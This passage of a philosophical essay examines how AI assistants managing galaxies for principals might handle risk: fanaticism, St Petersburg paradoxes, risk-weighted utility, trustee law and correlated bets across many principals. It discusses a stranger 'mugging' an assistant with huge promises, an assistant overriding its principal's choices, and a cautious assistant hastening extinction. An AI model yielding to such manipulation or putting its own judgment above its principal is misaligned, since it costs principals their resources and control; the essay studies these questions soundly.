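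Suppose the principal could find out exactly how much good exists elsewhere. The amount would be the same for both options, so it seems irrelevant to the choice, and whatever they learned, they would go back to preferring the sure galaxy. They know this in advance, yet until they do the research they must choose the gamble. Wilkinson thinks this inconsistency is more absurd than fanaticism. His example is research on the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists still have much to learn.

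Principals who put a ceiling on value must reject one of the argument's steps. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, the research can change their choice, so they don't know in advance what they would decide. If it applies only to the difference they make, they still prefer the sure galaxy and violate stochastic dominance.

### Prizes with no upper limit

Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that fanatics have the same inconsistency. His argument relies on a version of the St Petersburg gamble, in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads. The ticket holder gets two star systems if that happens on the first flip, four on the second, eight on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one star system to the average (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), and there are infinitely many possibilities, so the average is infinite.

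A linear principal should therefore give up their galaxy, or even a billion galaxies, for one ticket, although the chance that it pays more than one galaxy is only about one in 69 billion. Every ticket pays some finite amount, so whatever theirs pays, they would gladly swap the winnings for a new ticket. If there are two independent tickets, each is better, before it pays out, than any amount the other could pay. Russell reports that he and Yoaav Isaacs call gambles of this sort improper.

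Beckstead and Thomas show that every fanatical view leads to such gambles, with or without expected utility. On a fanatical view, there is a prize so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than one star system for certain, a second prize so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the first for certain, and so on. A ticket that offers all these prizes at these odds is better than every prize it could yield. This violates the principle that A is better than B if A is better than every possible result of B, since the principle would make the ticket better than itself.

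Russell objects to Wilkinson's argument for fanaticism. Suppose one ticket pays slightly more than another at the same odds, and separate coins decide what each pays. The better-paying ticket stochastically dominates the other, so a fanatic should prefer it. But whatever they learn it pays will be a finite number of star systems, which they will consider worse than the other ticket. This conflicts with the principle that one option can't be better than another if it would not be better given any possible answer to some question. Russell proves that this principle, stochastic dominance and fanaticism are inconsistent. Wilkinson's argument relies on the first two, so it can't be sound.

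Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant galaxies has a similar weakness because it relies on separability. Russell shows that separability also conflicts with stochastic dominance if only the total number of happy lives matters. Let *w* be the number of lives that a St Petersburg ticket creates, and let an extra coin flip determine what two other tickets, X and Y, create.

| Lives created | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
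|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg ticket | *w* | *w* |
| Ticket X | 1 | 2*w* − 1 |
| Ticket Y | 2*w* − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2*w* | 2*w* |

Ticket X has a one-half chance of creating one life, a quarter chance of three, an eighth chance of seven, and so on. That is one life fewer than the St Petersburg ticket at the same odds, so X is worse, and so is Y, for the same reason. If galaxies count independently, using the St Petersburg ticket in each of two galaxies must be better than using X in one and Y in the other. But both options result in exactly 2*w* lives in every case, where *w* is the number the St Petersburg ticket creates, so neither can be better.

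Someone could limit separability to gambles with finitely many results, which avoids the contradiction and still supports fanaticism. Russell sees no good reason for this limit, since distant events seem just as irrelevant to gambles with infinitely many results. He also describes a view that keeps separability in full. On this view, the value of each galaxy levels off separately, so filling one further can't always make up for losses in another. A principal who applied this to all 20 billion galaxies, with the same ceiling for each, would value galaxies linearly and accept the opening gamble. But they would not be a fanatic, because total value could never exceed 20 billion times the ceiling for one galaxy. Russell says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, and that every consistent view in this area is very strange.

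*Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (Christiano, 2022) gives a short proof that needs even fewer assumptions. It uses a series of prizes of 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 star systems and so on, each more than twice as good as the last. A lottery pays nothing with probability ½, one star system with probability ¼, three with probability ⅛, and so on. The proof then replaces every prize with a coin flip between nothing and the next prize up. A linear principal should prefer each replacement, since an even chance of three star systems is better than one for certain, and an even chance of nine is better than three for certain.

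The principal has improved every part of the lottery, so the new lottery should be better than the old one, but the two are identical. The new lottery pays nothing with probability ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + … = ½, one star system with probability ¼, and three with probability ⅛, just as the old one did.

Christiano thinks the easiest way to avoid the problem is to reject unbounded utility. But he notes that unbounded utility describes what someone prefers, and it isn't clear that people can reject their own preferences. So if a principal sincerely says that every extra galaxy is worth as much as the last, the proof is no reason for an assistant to pretend they said something else.

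The contradictions all involve gambles with infinitely many possible results. A linear principal can avoid them by having no preferences about such gambles, or by believing that enormous prizes are unlikely enough to keep every expected value finite. Commenters on Christiano's post suggest both. He replies that his own beliefs already seem to have the St Petersburg problem, because the expected number of happy people doesn't converge to a finite value.

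### Does the finite universe help?

The affectable universe contains a limited number of galaxies, so a principal who cares only about what happens in it can win only a limited amount. A St Petersburg ticket whose prize is capped at all the stars in the affectable universe is worth only about 72 star systems, so the linear principal should keep their galaxy rather than trade it for the ticket. The devil's offers are limited too. After ten swaps, the principal has a 99% chance of ten billion galaxies, and the eleventh swap can offer at most all 20 billion. They should accept it and then stop, with a 98.9% chance of owning every galaxy.

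A principal who values resources linearly should still take some very long shots, such as giving up their only galaxy for a one-in-ten-billion chance of all 20 billion. The gamble over common-sense utopia also needs no resources beyond the affectable universe. The limit on resources removes the paradoxes about infinitely many prizes but leaves many of the choices that make people doubt linear value.

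The limit is also only as certain as the cosmological model behind it. If someone who values resources linearly thinks there is a one-in-10³⁰ chance that some way exists to reach 10⁵⁰ galaxies, that possibility is worth 10²⁰ galaxies to them, which is more than everything inside the limit. To avoid this conclusion, they would have to be completely certain that no such way exists.

Wei Dai goes further in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, which looks for value outside this universe. If every mathematically possible universe exists, as one hypothesis holds, universes with far more computing power than this one may contain simulations of it. People inside a simulation might influence the larger universe by exploiting a flaw in the computer running the simulation or in its builders' psychology. The builders might also let them out, from kindness or because they want company. Dai suggests that a superintelligence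 could use part of this universe's resources to search for such opportunities.

He doesn't propose that anyone try this soon. Most of the reasoning can't be tested against experience, and a single philosophical mistake could waste more value than this universe contains. He therefore wants AI systems that can help people correct their philosophical errors instead of simply deferring to them. If an assistant never questioned its principal's reasoning, a principal who values resources linearly could lose a galaxy to one bad argument about other universes, but an assistant that overruled the principal might be acting on a bad argument of its own.

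Beckstead and Thomas illustrate how far this search could go with a future society that must divide vast resources between building an excellent utopia and researching ways to achieve infinite value. The research is hopeless, and the society becomes ever more confident of this, but never certain. If its members are fanatics, they will probably spend nearly everything on the research for as long as any doubt remains. Fanatics prefer any chance of an infinite prize, however small, to any finite good, because some finite prize at the same odds would be enough to persuade them, and an infinite prize is better.

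Beckstead and Thomas accept that fanaticism may make little difference today. A flourishing civilisation is probably best placed to find infinite value if it exists, so fanatics and non-fanatics may both want to protect the future. Their agreement would weaken once people own galaxies and must decide whether to live in them or use them up in the search.

### Mugging an assistant

A fanatic is easy to exploit. In a 2009 paper, Bostrom imagined an unarmed mugger who promises Blaise Pascal an enormous reward in exchange for his wallet. When Pascal doubts him, the mugger raises the reward. Wilkinson calls this case, known as Pascal's mugging, a compelling argument against fanaticism about one's own interests.

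Suppose an assistant acts for someone who values resources linearly. A stranger tells it that he comes from a larger universe and will create 10⁴⁰ galaxies of happy people there if it hands over its principal's galaxy. If the assistant gives this a one-in-10³⁹ chance of being true, the offer has an expected value of ten galaxies, so it should accept. If it thinks the chance is one in 10⁵⁰, the stranger can simply add another twenty zeros to his promise. This works whenever the probability the assistant assigns shrinks more slowly than the promised number grows.

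One defence is to assign lower probabilities to larger promises. If someone claims that one person controls the fate of *N* people, the assistant could divide the claim's probability by *N*, since hardly anyone could ever be in such a position. A larger promise would then add nothing to the expected value. Commenters on Christiano's post discuss such rules, which they call leverage penalties. Christiano isn't enthusiastic about adding one by hand. He argues that if one decision could affect so many people, that many people could also exist in ordinary situations and make similar choices, so the stakes of every decision would be just as large.

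The assistant can also compare the stranger's offer with other ways to pursue the same prize. If beings with such powers exist, giving the galaxy to the first person who claims to be one is probably a poor way to find them. Keeping the galaxy and investigating might well have a better chance. A rival could promise ten times as much if the assistant turns the stranger down. These are good reasons to refuse, but whether a linear principal keeps the galaxy then depends on whether one absurd story is slightly more likely than another, and nobody can estimate such probabilities.

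A ceiling on value gives much better protection. Suppose the principal's value is *w*/(*w*+*k*), with *k* at three galaxies. One galaxy gives them a quarter of the maximum, so they should hand it over only if the stranger is more than 25% likely to keep his promise. But if he asks for just one star system, they would lose about two trillionths of the maximum and could gain up to three-quarters of it. Taken alone, that deal is worth accepting if the chance he is telling the truth is better than about one in 400 billion.

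An assistant that paid in such cases would soon receive billions of similar messages, so it should judge the policy of paying, not each payment. For the principal with a ceiling, this is enough reason to refuse, because paying everyone who asked would use up the galaxy, and no set of implausible promises is worth that much. The same argument doesn't rule out paying for a linear principal, since a stranger can always promise enough to outweigh the resources the whole policy would use. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, discounting small probabilities would also protect people from the mugger, without limiting how much they can value.

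## Can a person refuse such gambles without capping value?

Capping value changes the utilities in an expected utility calculation. A principal who thinks every galaxy is worth as much as the last can instead keep those utilities and change the rule that combines them with probabilities. Tomas needs a theory of this kind because he values galaxies linearly but dislikes risk as such. So does anyone who wants to refuse the mugger without denying that his prize would be as good as he claims.

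### Giving worse outcomes more weight

The best-developed theory of this type is risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak set out in 2013. It adds a risk function, *r*, which turns probabilities into weights. To value a gamble, start with the utility of its worst outcome. Then add the improvement from that outcome to the next one up, multiplied by *r* of the probability of doing at least that well, and continue up to the best outcome. For three outcomes with utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ u₃ and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃:

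REU = u₁ + *r*(p₂ + p₃) × (u₂ − u₁) + *r*(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

The function *r* has to rise continuously from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *r*(p) = p², a 90% chance of an improvement adds 81% of the improvement's value, and a 50% chance adds only 25%.

The opening gamble guarantees at least one star system and offers a 50% chance of almost three galaxies more. If Tomas has *r*(p) = p², his certainty equivalent is a quarter of three galaxies, or about 0.75 galaxies, compared with 1.5 under expected utility. His assistant should refuse unless the chance of winning is above about 58%. Tomas in effect values a gamble at the average of the worse of two independent runs, because p² is the chance that both runs reach a given level.

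Ana, whose value follows the square root of the number of galaxies, also found the gamble worth 0.75 galaxies. The two should choose differently if each has a second galaxy that isn't at stake. Ana would then choose between two galaxies and an even chance of four or one. That gamble is worth 2.25 galaxies to her, so she should accept. Tomas values it at 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.75 galaxies and should still refuse.

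The theory also explains why someone with linear values might choose a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a 10% chance of one twenty times as large, with extinction otherwise. The 10% chance gets a weight of 1%, so the gamble is worth only a fifth as much as the guaranteed utopia.

But Tomas is still a fanatic. His risk function shrinks small chances but never to zero, so a large enough prize always makes up for it. He should accept all 50,000 of the devil's swaps, because each one multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its weight by only 0.2%. The limited size of the affectable universe helps him more than it helps an expected-value maximizer. Tomas should give up his galaxy for all 20 billion galaxies only if the chance is better than about 1 in 141,000, while an expected-value maximizer would go as low as 1 in 20 billion. Even so, he should trade a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a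 one-in-ten-billion chance of a near-best future worth about 10²² such utopias.

### Is this kind of caution consistent?

Suppose someone draws one of a hundred numbered balls, and Tomas has to choose between two tickets. The safe ticket pays one galaxy for balls 1 to 11. The risky ticket pays nothing for ball 1 and two galaxies for balls 2 to 11. Both tickets pay the same amount for balls 12 to 100. If that amount is one galaxy, the safe ticket is worth 1 to Tomas and the risky one 0.99, so he should choose the safe one. If that amount is zero, the safe ticket is worth 0.012 and the risky one 0.02, so he should choose the risky one.

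This violates the sure-thing principle, which holds that a choice shouldn't depend on events in which both options have the same result. The economist Maurice Allais described the pattern in 1953 with an example about money. Many people prefer a guaranteed million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. No utility function makes both choices maximize expected utility.

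*Replies to Commentators* (Buchak 2017) defends Allais's pattern as reasonable, because only the certain million guarantees that a person won't end up with nothing. Buchak cites two experiments from 1968 that asked people to pick the more logical of two prepared explanations. In one, 80% picked the reasoning behind Allais's pattern, and in the other, which described the options less numerically, about half did. This is modest evidence that the reasoning is sound, but it suggests that many people who choose this way aren't simply making a mistake.

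Tomas's caution can also cost him money over a series of choices. In the philosopher James Joyce's example, Jacob values money linearly and has the same risk function as Tomas. One bookie sells a bet for 10 cents that pays a dollar if an event with a 30% chance occurs. Another bookie will buy the same bet from him for 50 cents. Considering each offer separately, Jacob would pay at most 9 cents for the bet and want at least 51 cents to sell it, so he turns both bookies down and misses a certain profit of 40 cents. Buchak replies that Jacob should compare whole plans, and the best plan is to deal with both bookies. If he doesn't know about the second bookie, she sees nothing irrational in missing the profit. An assistant acting for Tomas would therefore have to look ahead and stick to its plan, even when the next step looks bad on its own.

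A different difficulty arises when Tomas looks ahead to many gambles. Thoma's *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* discusses a colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson who refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Tomas's risk function leads to the same choices, since one bet is worth −$25 to him and a hundred are worth over $4,000. The opening gamble is similar, with an even chance of winning two galaxies or losing one. If Tomas owned a hundred galaxies and could bet each one independently, the hundred gambles together would be worth about 141 galaxies to him, so he should accept them all, although he should refuse any one alone.

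Thoma points out that everyone faces a long series of risky choices. A person who plans for the whole series should accept nearly every small bet with a positive average return, just as expected utility theory recommends. If people may instead decide how many choices to consider at once, a theory that allows risk aversion permits almost any choice. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* similarly argues that all but the most risk-averse people, thinking about a series of moral decisions as a whole, would prefer always to choose the option with the highest expected value.

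These arguments are much weaker for a principal who would be betting their only galaxy, because losing would leave them almost nothing to bet with later. But they do mean that to work out what Tomas should do, an assistant needs to know which other gambles he will face as well as the terms of the current one.

The assistant also needs to know how uncertain the value of a galaxy is. In a commentary on Buchak's book, Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg noted that money is a gamble, since nobody knows how much good it will do them. Buchak agrees that her theory applies only to final outcomes. Suppose each galaxy has an independent 50% chance of being worth two units of good and is otherwise worthless. Keeping one galaxy is then also a gamble, worth 0.5 units to Tomas. The opening gamble is worth about 0.52, so he should accept it.

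### Ignoring the smallest chances

A principal can deal with long odds more directly by treating any probability below some threshold as zero, which is the defence against the mugger that Kosonen considers. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, notes that the naturalist Buffon called such chances "morally impossible" in 1777 and the philosopher Smith called them "rationally negligible" in 2014. If the threshold is one in a billion, the assistant of a linear principal should accept the opening gamble, which is still worth 1.5 galaxies. It should refuse a one-in-ten-billion chance of winning all 20 billion galaxies, however much the principal values them.

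Wherever the threshold lies, a tiny difference in probability can determine whether a gamble has any value. If the threshold is one in a billion, a slightly higher chance of getting all 20 billion galaxies is worth 20 galaxies, while a slightly lower chance is worth nothing. A threshold this low also does little to stop the devil, because the principal should accept 20,712 swaps before refusing one, and would be left with a ticket that has about a one-in-a-billion chance of working. A threshold of one in a thousand would stop the swaps much sooner, but the principal would then have to ignore a one-in-two-thousand chance of losing everything they own.

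The rule also depends on how finely someone divides up the outcomes. Suppose the three galaxies on offer contain between 290 and 310 billion usable star systems, with every number equally likely. Each exact number then has a chance of about one in 40 billion, so the assistant would ignore every possible way of winning. If it rounds to the nearest billion, it would take the prize into account again.

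The assistant can avoid this problem by applying the threshold to the chance of getting at least a given amount, so that it ignores only the extreme ends of the range. This amounts to using a risk function *r* that stays at zero until the probability reaches one in a billion. Buchak's theory excludes such functions because it requires *r* to always increase. Someone who used one would be indifferent between a free one-in-ten-billion chance of a galaxy and no chance at all.

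Small risks also add up. Suppose the assistant can gain one star system a year by taking a one-in-ten-billion risk of losing the principal's galaxy. The expected loss is ten star systems a year, but the risk is below the threshold, so the assistant accepts it every year. After ten billion years, the chance that the galaxy is gone is 63%. Treating all those years as one decision solves this, but the assistant then needs a way to decide which choices belong together. If eight billion assistants each took the risk for a single year, their principals would together lose 0.8 galaxies on average and gain 0.08, although no assistant took a risk above the threshold.

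### Requiring only stochastic dominance

Tarsney proposes a much weaker rule, which allows any option unless another stochastically dominates it. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of good and a better chance of reaching some level. Under this rule, a person may take or refuse the opening gamble, because keeping the galaxy gives a better chance of having at least one galaxy and the gamble gives a better chance of having at least three. On its own, the rule is far too permissive, since it allows someone to choose a 51% chance of saving ten lives over a 50% chance of saving a thousand.

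Stochastic dominance rules out many more choices when the person is uncertain about everything else. Tarsney imagines Methuselah, the only sentient being in the universe, who can have either 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. Now suppose that a box will afterwards add or subtract a random number of years, typically thousands. Methuselah can no longer guarantee himself 100 years, and the gamble gives him a better chance of reaching any total he hopes for. If he prefers more happy years to fewer, he no longer has a reason to refuse the gamble.

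The opening gamble works the same way for a principal who cares about the total good in the universe. Compared with keeping the share, it either adds two galaxies or takes one away. For any given level of total good, winning lifts the total to that level if it would otherwise fall short by up to two galaxies, and losing drops the total below that level if it would otherwise exceed it by less than one. The first range is twice as wide, so if the total's probability is spread fairly evenly, the gamble raises the chance of reaching each level.

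Tarsney proves that this holds for a gamble of this shape if the probability density never falls by more than half across three units (here, galaxies). For a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponentially shrinking tails, it is enough that the middle half spans about three galaxies' worth of good. A principal who is this uncertain should accept the opening gamble, whatever their attitude to risk. That includes Tomas, because Buchak's theory never recommends a dominated option. His refusal makes sense only if he cares about his own share or the difference he makes, rather than about happy people wherever they live.

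Tarsney thinks people's uncertainty about the total value in the universe must span at least the equivalent of a billion human lives, and perhaps far more. A billion lives is enough for most decisions people make today, but a galaxy could hold 10²¹ people, so decisions about galaxies require much wider uncertainty. Doubts about alien civilisations, or about how well other owners will use their galaxies, could make it wide enough. Even then, the principal may refuse the gamble if they are certain that the good elsewhere can't fall below some minimum, because keeping their share guarantees a total at least one galaxy's worth of value above that minimum and the gamble doesn't. Tarsney argues that such certainty is unjustified, since nobody knows of an upper limit on the size of the universe or whether the average life in it is good or bad. He leaves open how to extend his argument to an infinite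 universe.

Long shots become compulsory only when the background value is far more uncertain than it has to be for likelier gambles. In one of Tarsney's examples, the background value follows a Laplace distribution and has a 95% chance of being within 500 lives of its centre. A gamble has a 50% chance of losing one life and a smaller chance of saving two. The gamble is better on average than doing nothing if the chance of success is above 25%, and compulsory above about 25.2%. If success saves 2,000 lives instead, the gamble is better on average above 0.025% but compulsory only above about 0.3%.

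When the alternative is a certain good, a gamble is never compulsory if the probability of winning is low enough, however large the prize. The threshold is roughly the size of the certain good divided by the width of the middle half of the background distribution. If that width is a million galaxies, the principal may keep their one galaxy whenever the chance of winning is much less than one in a million, no matter how much the mugger raises the prize. They may also give up the galaxy and gamble if that has the higher expected value.

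This limit comes from the principal's own uncertainty and applies to the combined probability of all the ways of winning, so describing the outcomes more finely doesn't change it. But it can be uncomfortably low. If the span is a trillion galaxies, the principal must give up their galaxy for a one-in-a-hundred-billion chance of a large enough prize. Tarsney accepts results like this because he trusts the argument for stochastic dominance more than intuitions about long odds. When the rule permits both options, the assistant's choice still depends on what the principal prefers.

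### Would risk aversion favour extinction?

Pettigrew shows in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022) that giving more weight to bad outcomes can lead to the conclusion that we should hasten human extinction. His model measures value in years of extraordinarily happy human life. The most likely future is mediocre, with a value of 10¹¹, and there is a 1% chance of extinction within a century. The other two futures last a billion years and are far less likely, but they largely determine the result.

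| Future | Value | Probability | Contribution to expected value | Contribution if *r*(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁴ | about 10⁹ |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | −10¹² | about −2 × 10¹² |

Expected value gives the happy future a hundred times the weight of the miserable one, but *r*(p) = p² gives the miserable future about 2,000 times the weight of the happy one. Extinction prevents both, so a donor with this risk function who can change the probability of extinction by one in 100,000 should raise it. The same conclusion follows from *r*(p) = p^1.5, even though that function is mild enough that a linear principal should accept the opening gamble, whose certainty equivalent would be 1.06 galaxies.

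Pettigrew expects many readers to conclude that something must be wrong with the theory of value or the ethics behind the calculation, but takes no position. The result is also sensitive to the value assigned to the happy future. If art and knowledge make that future more than about 2.5 times as good, without making the miserable one any worse, the donor with *r*(p) = p^1.5 should prevent extinction after all. With an exponent of 1.6, the happy future would have to be more than about eight times as good.

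Even a very cautious donor probably has better options than hastening extinction. In this model, hastening extinction helps only by making the miserable future less likely, and it reduces that probability by only about one part in 100,000. If the donor could reduce it by a larger proportion directly, for example by making it harder for a small group to enslave everyone else, they should do that instead.

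Ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't favour extinction here. If we ignore probabilities below one in a million, we exclude the miserable future but keep the happy one. Raising the threshold to one in 10,000 excludes both, leaving a mediocre future that is still far better than extinction.

Uncertainty about the rest of the universe could also keep a risk-averse donor from favouring extinction, if they care about the total good in the universe. In Pettigrew's model, if that uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution whose middle half spans at least 6 × 10¹⁸ happy years, spending money to prevent extinction stochastically dominates spending it to hasten extinction. No risk function of Buchak's kind can then favour hastening it. This is far more uncertainty than Tarsney's minimum of a billion lives, but much less than the value of one well-populated galaxy. If humanity might settle other galaxies,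 the best and worst futures are further apart, and the uncertainty has to grow in proportion. The argument doesn't apply to a donor who cares only about what happens to humanity.

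## Whose attitude to risk should the assistant follow?

Someone who values galaxies linearly and is neutral about risk should take the opening gamble. Tomas also values them linearly, but he dislikes risk and should refuse. An assistant that manages both people's shares could follow each person's attitude to risk. It could also apply one cautious rule to everybody, a rule chosen for society as a whole, or whatever attitude it picked up in training.

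Ana's case is easy. She refuses the gamble because two more galaxies would add little to anything she cares about, so an assistant that overrode her would be pursuing something she doesn't want. People like Tomas are harder, because they are still cautious after we account for how much they value each outcome. Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) illustrates the problem with a medical choice. One treatment is certain to shorten a patient's life by two years, and another has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years, or 1.8 on average. If the patient values every year equally and reasonable people could still choose either treatment, a relative deciding for the patient needs to know more than the patient's values and the odds.

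Thoma sees three possible answers. The relative may be free to apply any reasonable attitude, including their own. They may instead have to apply one particular attitude, whoever the patient is, or defer to the patient's. She adds that the duty to defer may be stronger when someone makes a choice that would ordinarily be the other person's than when a policymaker makes a decision that merely affects them. How to manage a person's own galaxy would ordinarily be their choice.

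### Proxies and tools

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, describe two ways to design an AI that acts for a user. A proxy agent represents its user and should copy their attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool is a product for getting good outcomes, and its developer sets its attitude to risk or keeps it within narrow limits.

The case for an assistant following the user's attitude to risk starts from ordinary choices. Nate and Kate both like restaurant A more than twice as much as restaurant B, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at A. B takes reservations. Nate tries his luck at A, and Kate books B. An assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds would send both to the same restaurant, and one of them would think it had chosen badly. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that people's attitudes to risk affect which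 actions they approve of and how far they trust whoever acts for them. The philosopher Nicholas Makins argued in 2023 that doctors, too, should consider patients' attitudes to risk as well as their preferences about outcomes, according to Philosophy and Medicine's *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk seeking patients*.

The case for tools rests largely on the risks to people other than the user. An AI that copies a reckless user's attitude to risk could harm outsiders and expose its developer to legal and moral liability. It might also create what Clatterbuck and colleagues call a responsibility gap, where nobody can be held responsible for the harm.

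Human agents work under both arrangements. A personal assistant and their client agree on the assistant's duties, while professional bodies regulate how lawyers treat their clients. Clatterbuck and colleagues say that the right arrangement depends on the stakes, whether the relationship is voluntary and how it affects outsiders. By those standards, an AI assistant should act as a proxy when its principal bets an unsettled galaxy and nobody else can lose anything. If the principal wants to attack a neighbour's galaxy at the same odds, the neighbour has not agreed to the risk, and the developer has good reason to forbid the attack. Such a limit still leaves the principal free to gamble with their own resources.

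### A cautious default

The assistant may not know the attitude to risk of the person it acts for. For such cases, Buchak, whose theory of risk fits Tomas, proposed in 2017 that we apply the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. Thoma explains in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that the reason is to err on the side of caution when choosing for someone else. If we do know the person's attitude, Buchak thinks we have to defer to it.

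The rule makes sense if a principal has a stronger complaint about a bet they didn't want than about one they missed. If the assistant bets a galaxy and loses, a principal who would have refused can object that it gambled with their property without permission. A principal who would have accepted a bet that the assistant declined has lost a chance, but still has what they started with.

How cautious the rule makes the assistant depends on what it covers. Suppose the assistant knows that the principal values galaxies linearly, and takes *r*(p) = p³ as the most cautious reasonable risk function. This is more cautious than Tomas's function, since it gives a 50% chance a weight of only 12.5%. The assistant should then accept the opening gamble only if the chance of winning is above 69%, compared with 58% for Tomas and 33% for someone who simply maximises expected value. That extra caution seems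 tolerable when the assistant doesn't know the principal's attitude to risk. But suppose the assistant is also unsure what extra galaxies are worth to the principal, and makes a cautious guess about that too. If a ceiling as low as the one in *w*/(*w*+1) counts as reasonable, it should accept only if the chance of losing is below about 1 in 225 billion. The default is therefore only as sensible as the range of attitudes it treats as reasonable, and nobody has settled that range for stakes this large.

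Some philosophers doubt that one must always be cautious when choosing for others. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that one may sometimes choose a riskier option for another person, even if its average result is worse, given a justification that the person could accept however the gamble turns out. Hecht thinks this justification is easier to give when the chooser and the affected person are both vulnerable and every option is bad. Suppose an invader is about to take most of a principal's galaxy. The assistant can surrender and keep a tenth of it, or fight with an 8% chance of keeping everything and lose it all otherwise. Surrender is better on average, and a cautious default would require it, but it isn't obvious that fighting would wrong the principal.

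According to *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Luc Bovens, unlike Buchak, thinks it perfectly reasonable to choose more conservatively for people than they would choose for themselves, even if their own choices would be rational and well informed. Evidence about how people behave doesn't help settle this disagreement. The same article cites a 2020 meta-analysis which found that the decisions people make for others have little to do with what they predict those others would decide. People are sometimes more cautious when choosing for someone else, but not consistently.

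A more serious problem is that a cautious attitude to risk can lead to drastic choices. If a donor cares about humanity's whole future, strong risk aversion can favour hastening extinction, as in Pettigrew's model. An assistant that adopted this attitude only because it didn't know the donor's could act to hasten extinction out of caution. The default works best for a person's own holdings, where the cautious option usually leaves them with what they have.

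### What the law asks of trustees

Trustees hold and invest property for other people, and have to choose a level of risk on their behalf. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law of 1994 that most American states have adopted, tells them to set objectives for risk and return that suit the trust's purposes and the beneficiaries' circumstances. They must judge each investment as part of the whole portfolio, and diversify unless special circumstances make that unwise. Courts look at what the trustee knew at the time, so a trustee who took a sensible risk and lost money has not broken the rule. In England and Wales, the Trustee Act 2000 similarly requires trustees to consider whether investments suit the trust and whether they need to diversify.

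These duties are less cautious than Buchak's default because they don't require the safest investment available. A trustee who kept a young child's inheritance in cash for decades could be at fault. But the duties would rule out the opening gamble in almost any trust, because it stakes everything on a single event. The person who sets up a trust can relax most of these duties in writing, and a principal who values galaxies linearly could authorise the gamble in the same way.

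Diversification is also a better default than plain caution for an assistant that knows little about its principal. Splitting one risky stake into many independent ones, as people do when they pool their claims on distant galaxies, would benefit both Tomas and Ana and would be no worse for a principal whose utility is linear in resources. The main exceptions are people who want risk for its own sake or need a long shot to overtake a rival.

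Trustees also owe loyalty to the beneficiaries of each trust. They may not sacrifice one trust's money for larger gains to other clients. A system that managed shares for millions of people would often have the opportunity to do this.

### One system choosing for a million people

Artificial agents make decisions on behalf of humans, but it is often unclear which humans. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. An agent could stand in for the individual who would otherwise have made the choice, such as the owner of a self-driving car, or for those who control many agents at once, such as designers and regulators.

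In one of Thoma's cases, an automated rescue centre can send its team either to an accident where it would certainly save one person or to one where it would have a 50% chance of saving three. A human coordinator who faced this choice once could reasonably choose the certain rescue. But suppose a designer has to decide how the system will act in a hundred independent cases like this. Always choosing the certain rescue would save 100 people, while always gambling would save 150 on average, with less than half a percent chance of saving fewer than 100. The safe policy would be very hard to defend to the public.

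A second case concerns a self-driving car. Staying in its lane has a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian, and changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Many drivers would stay in lane to avoid any chance of killing two. Over 100,000 independent cases, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. In both cases Thoma concludes that an agent acting for individuals should be allowed some caution, while one acting for designers or regulators should be risk-neutral in each individual choice.

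This conclusion needs the bets to be independent. Suppose one system manages a million principals with one galaxy each, and each has a separate offer of the opening gamble. Refusing every offer leaves a million galaxies. What accepting them all would do depends on how the bets are connected:

| What decides the bets | Total if all accept | Value to a planner with Tomas's attitude |
|---|---|---|
| A separate event for each | 1.5 million galaxies, give or take 1,500 | almost 1.5 million |
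| Separate events, but the system's forecasts are good or bad for everyone | 2.4 million or 600,000 | 1.05 million |
| One event for all | 3 million or almost nothing | 750,000 |

In the middle row, the system's forecasts are equally likely to be good, giving each bet an 80% chance of winning, or bad, giving each a 20% chance. Every principal therefore has a 50% chance overall, the same as in the other two rows. For the planner, the first row is nearly a sure gain, the second is barely worth accepting, and the third is the same as the opening gamble but a million times larger. Adding more principals doesn't help in the lower two rows. With a billion of them, the total in the middle row would be either 2.4 billion or 600 million.

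The middle row probably describes AI assistants best. If millions of them are copies of one model, they will make the same mistakes about how likely aliens are or how well a probe works. In the extreme case, a single system managing all 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe could bet nearly the whole human future on one event, even though each account showed only a 50% risk. A rule for society could limit the total that assistants stake on the same event. Assistants would still follow each principal's attitude to risk, except when too many principals want the same bet.

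The total also ignores who bears the losses. That is acceptable in the rescue case, where only the number of lives saved matters. In the first row of the table, though, about half a million principals end up with one star system each, and the other half million's gains do not help Ana if she is among the losers. Thoma acknowledges that risk-averse individuals would not endorse the policy. The total justifies accepting the bets only if the principals care about the total good or the system shares out the winnings.

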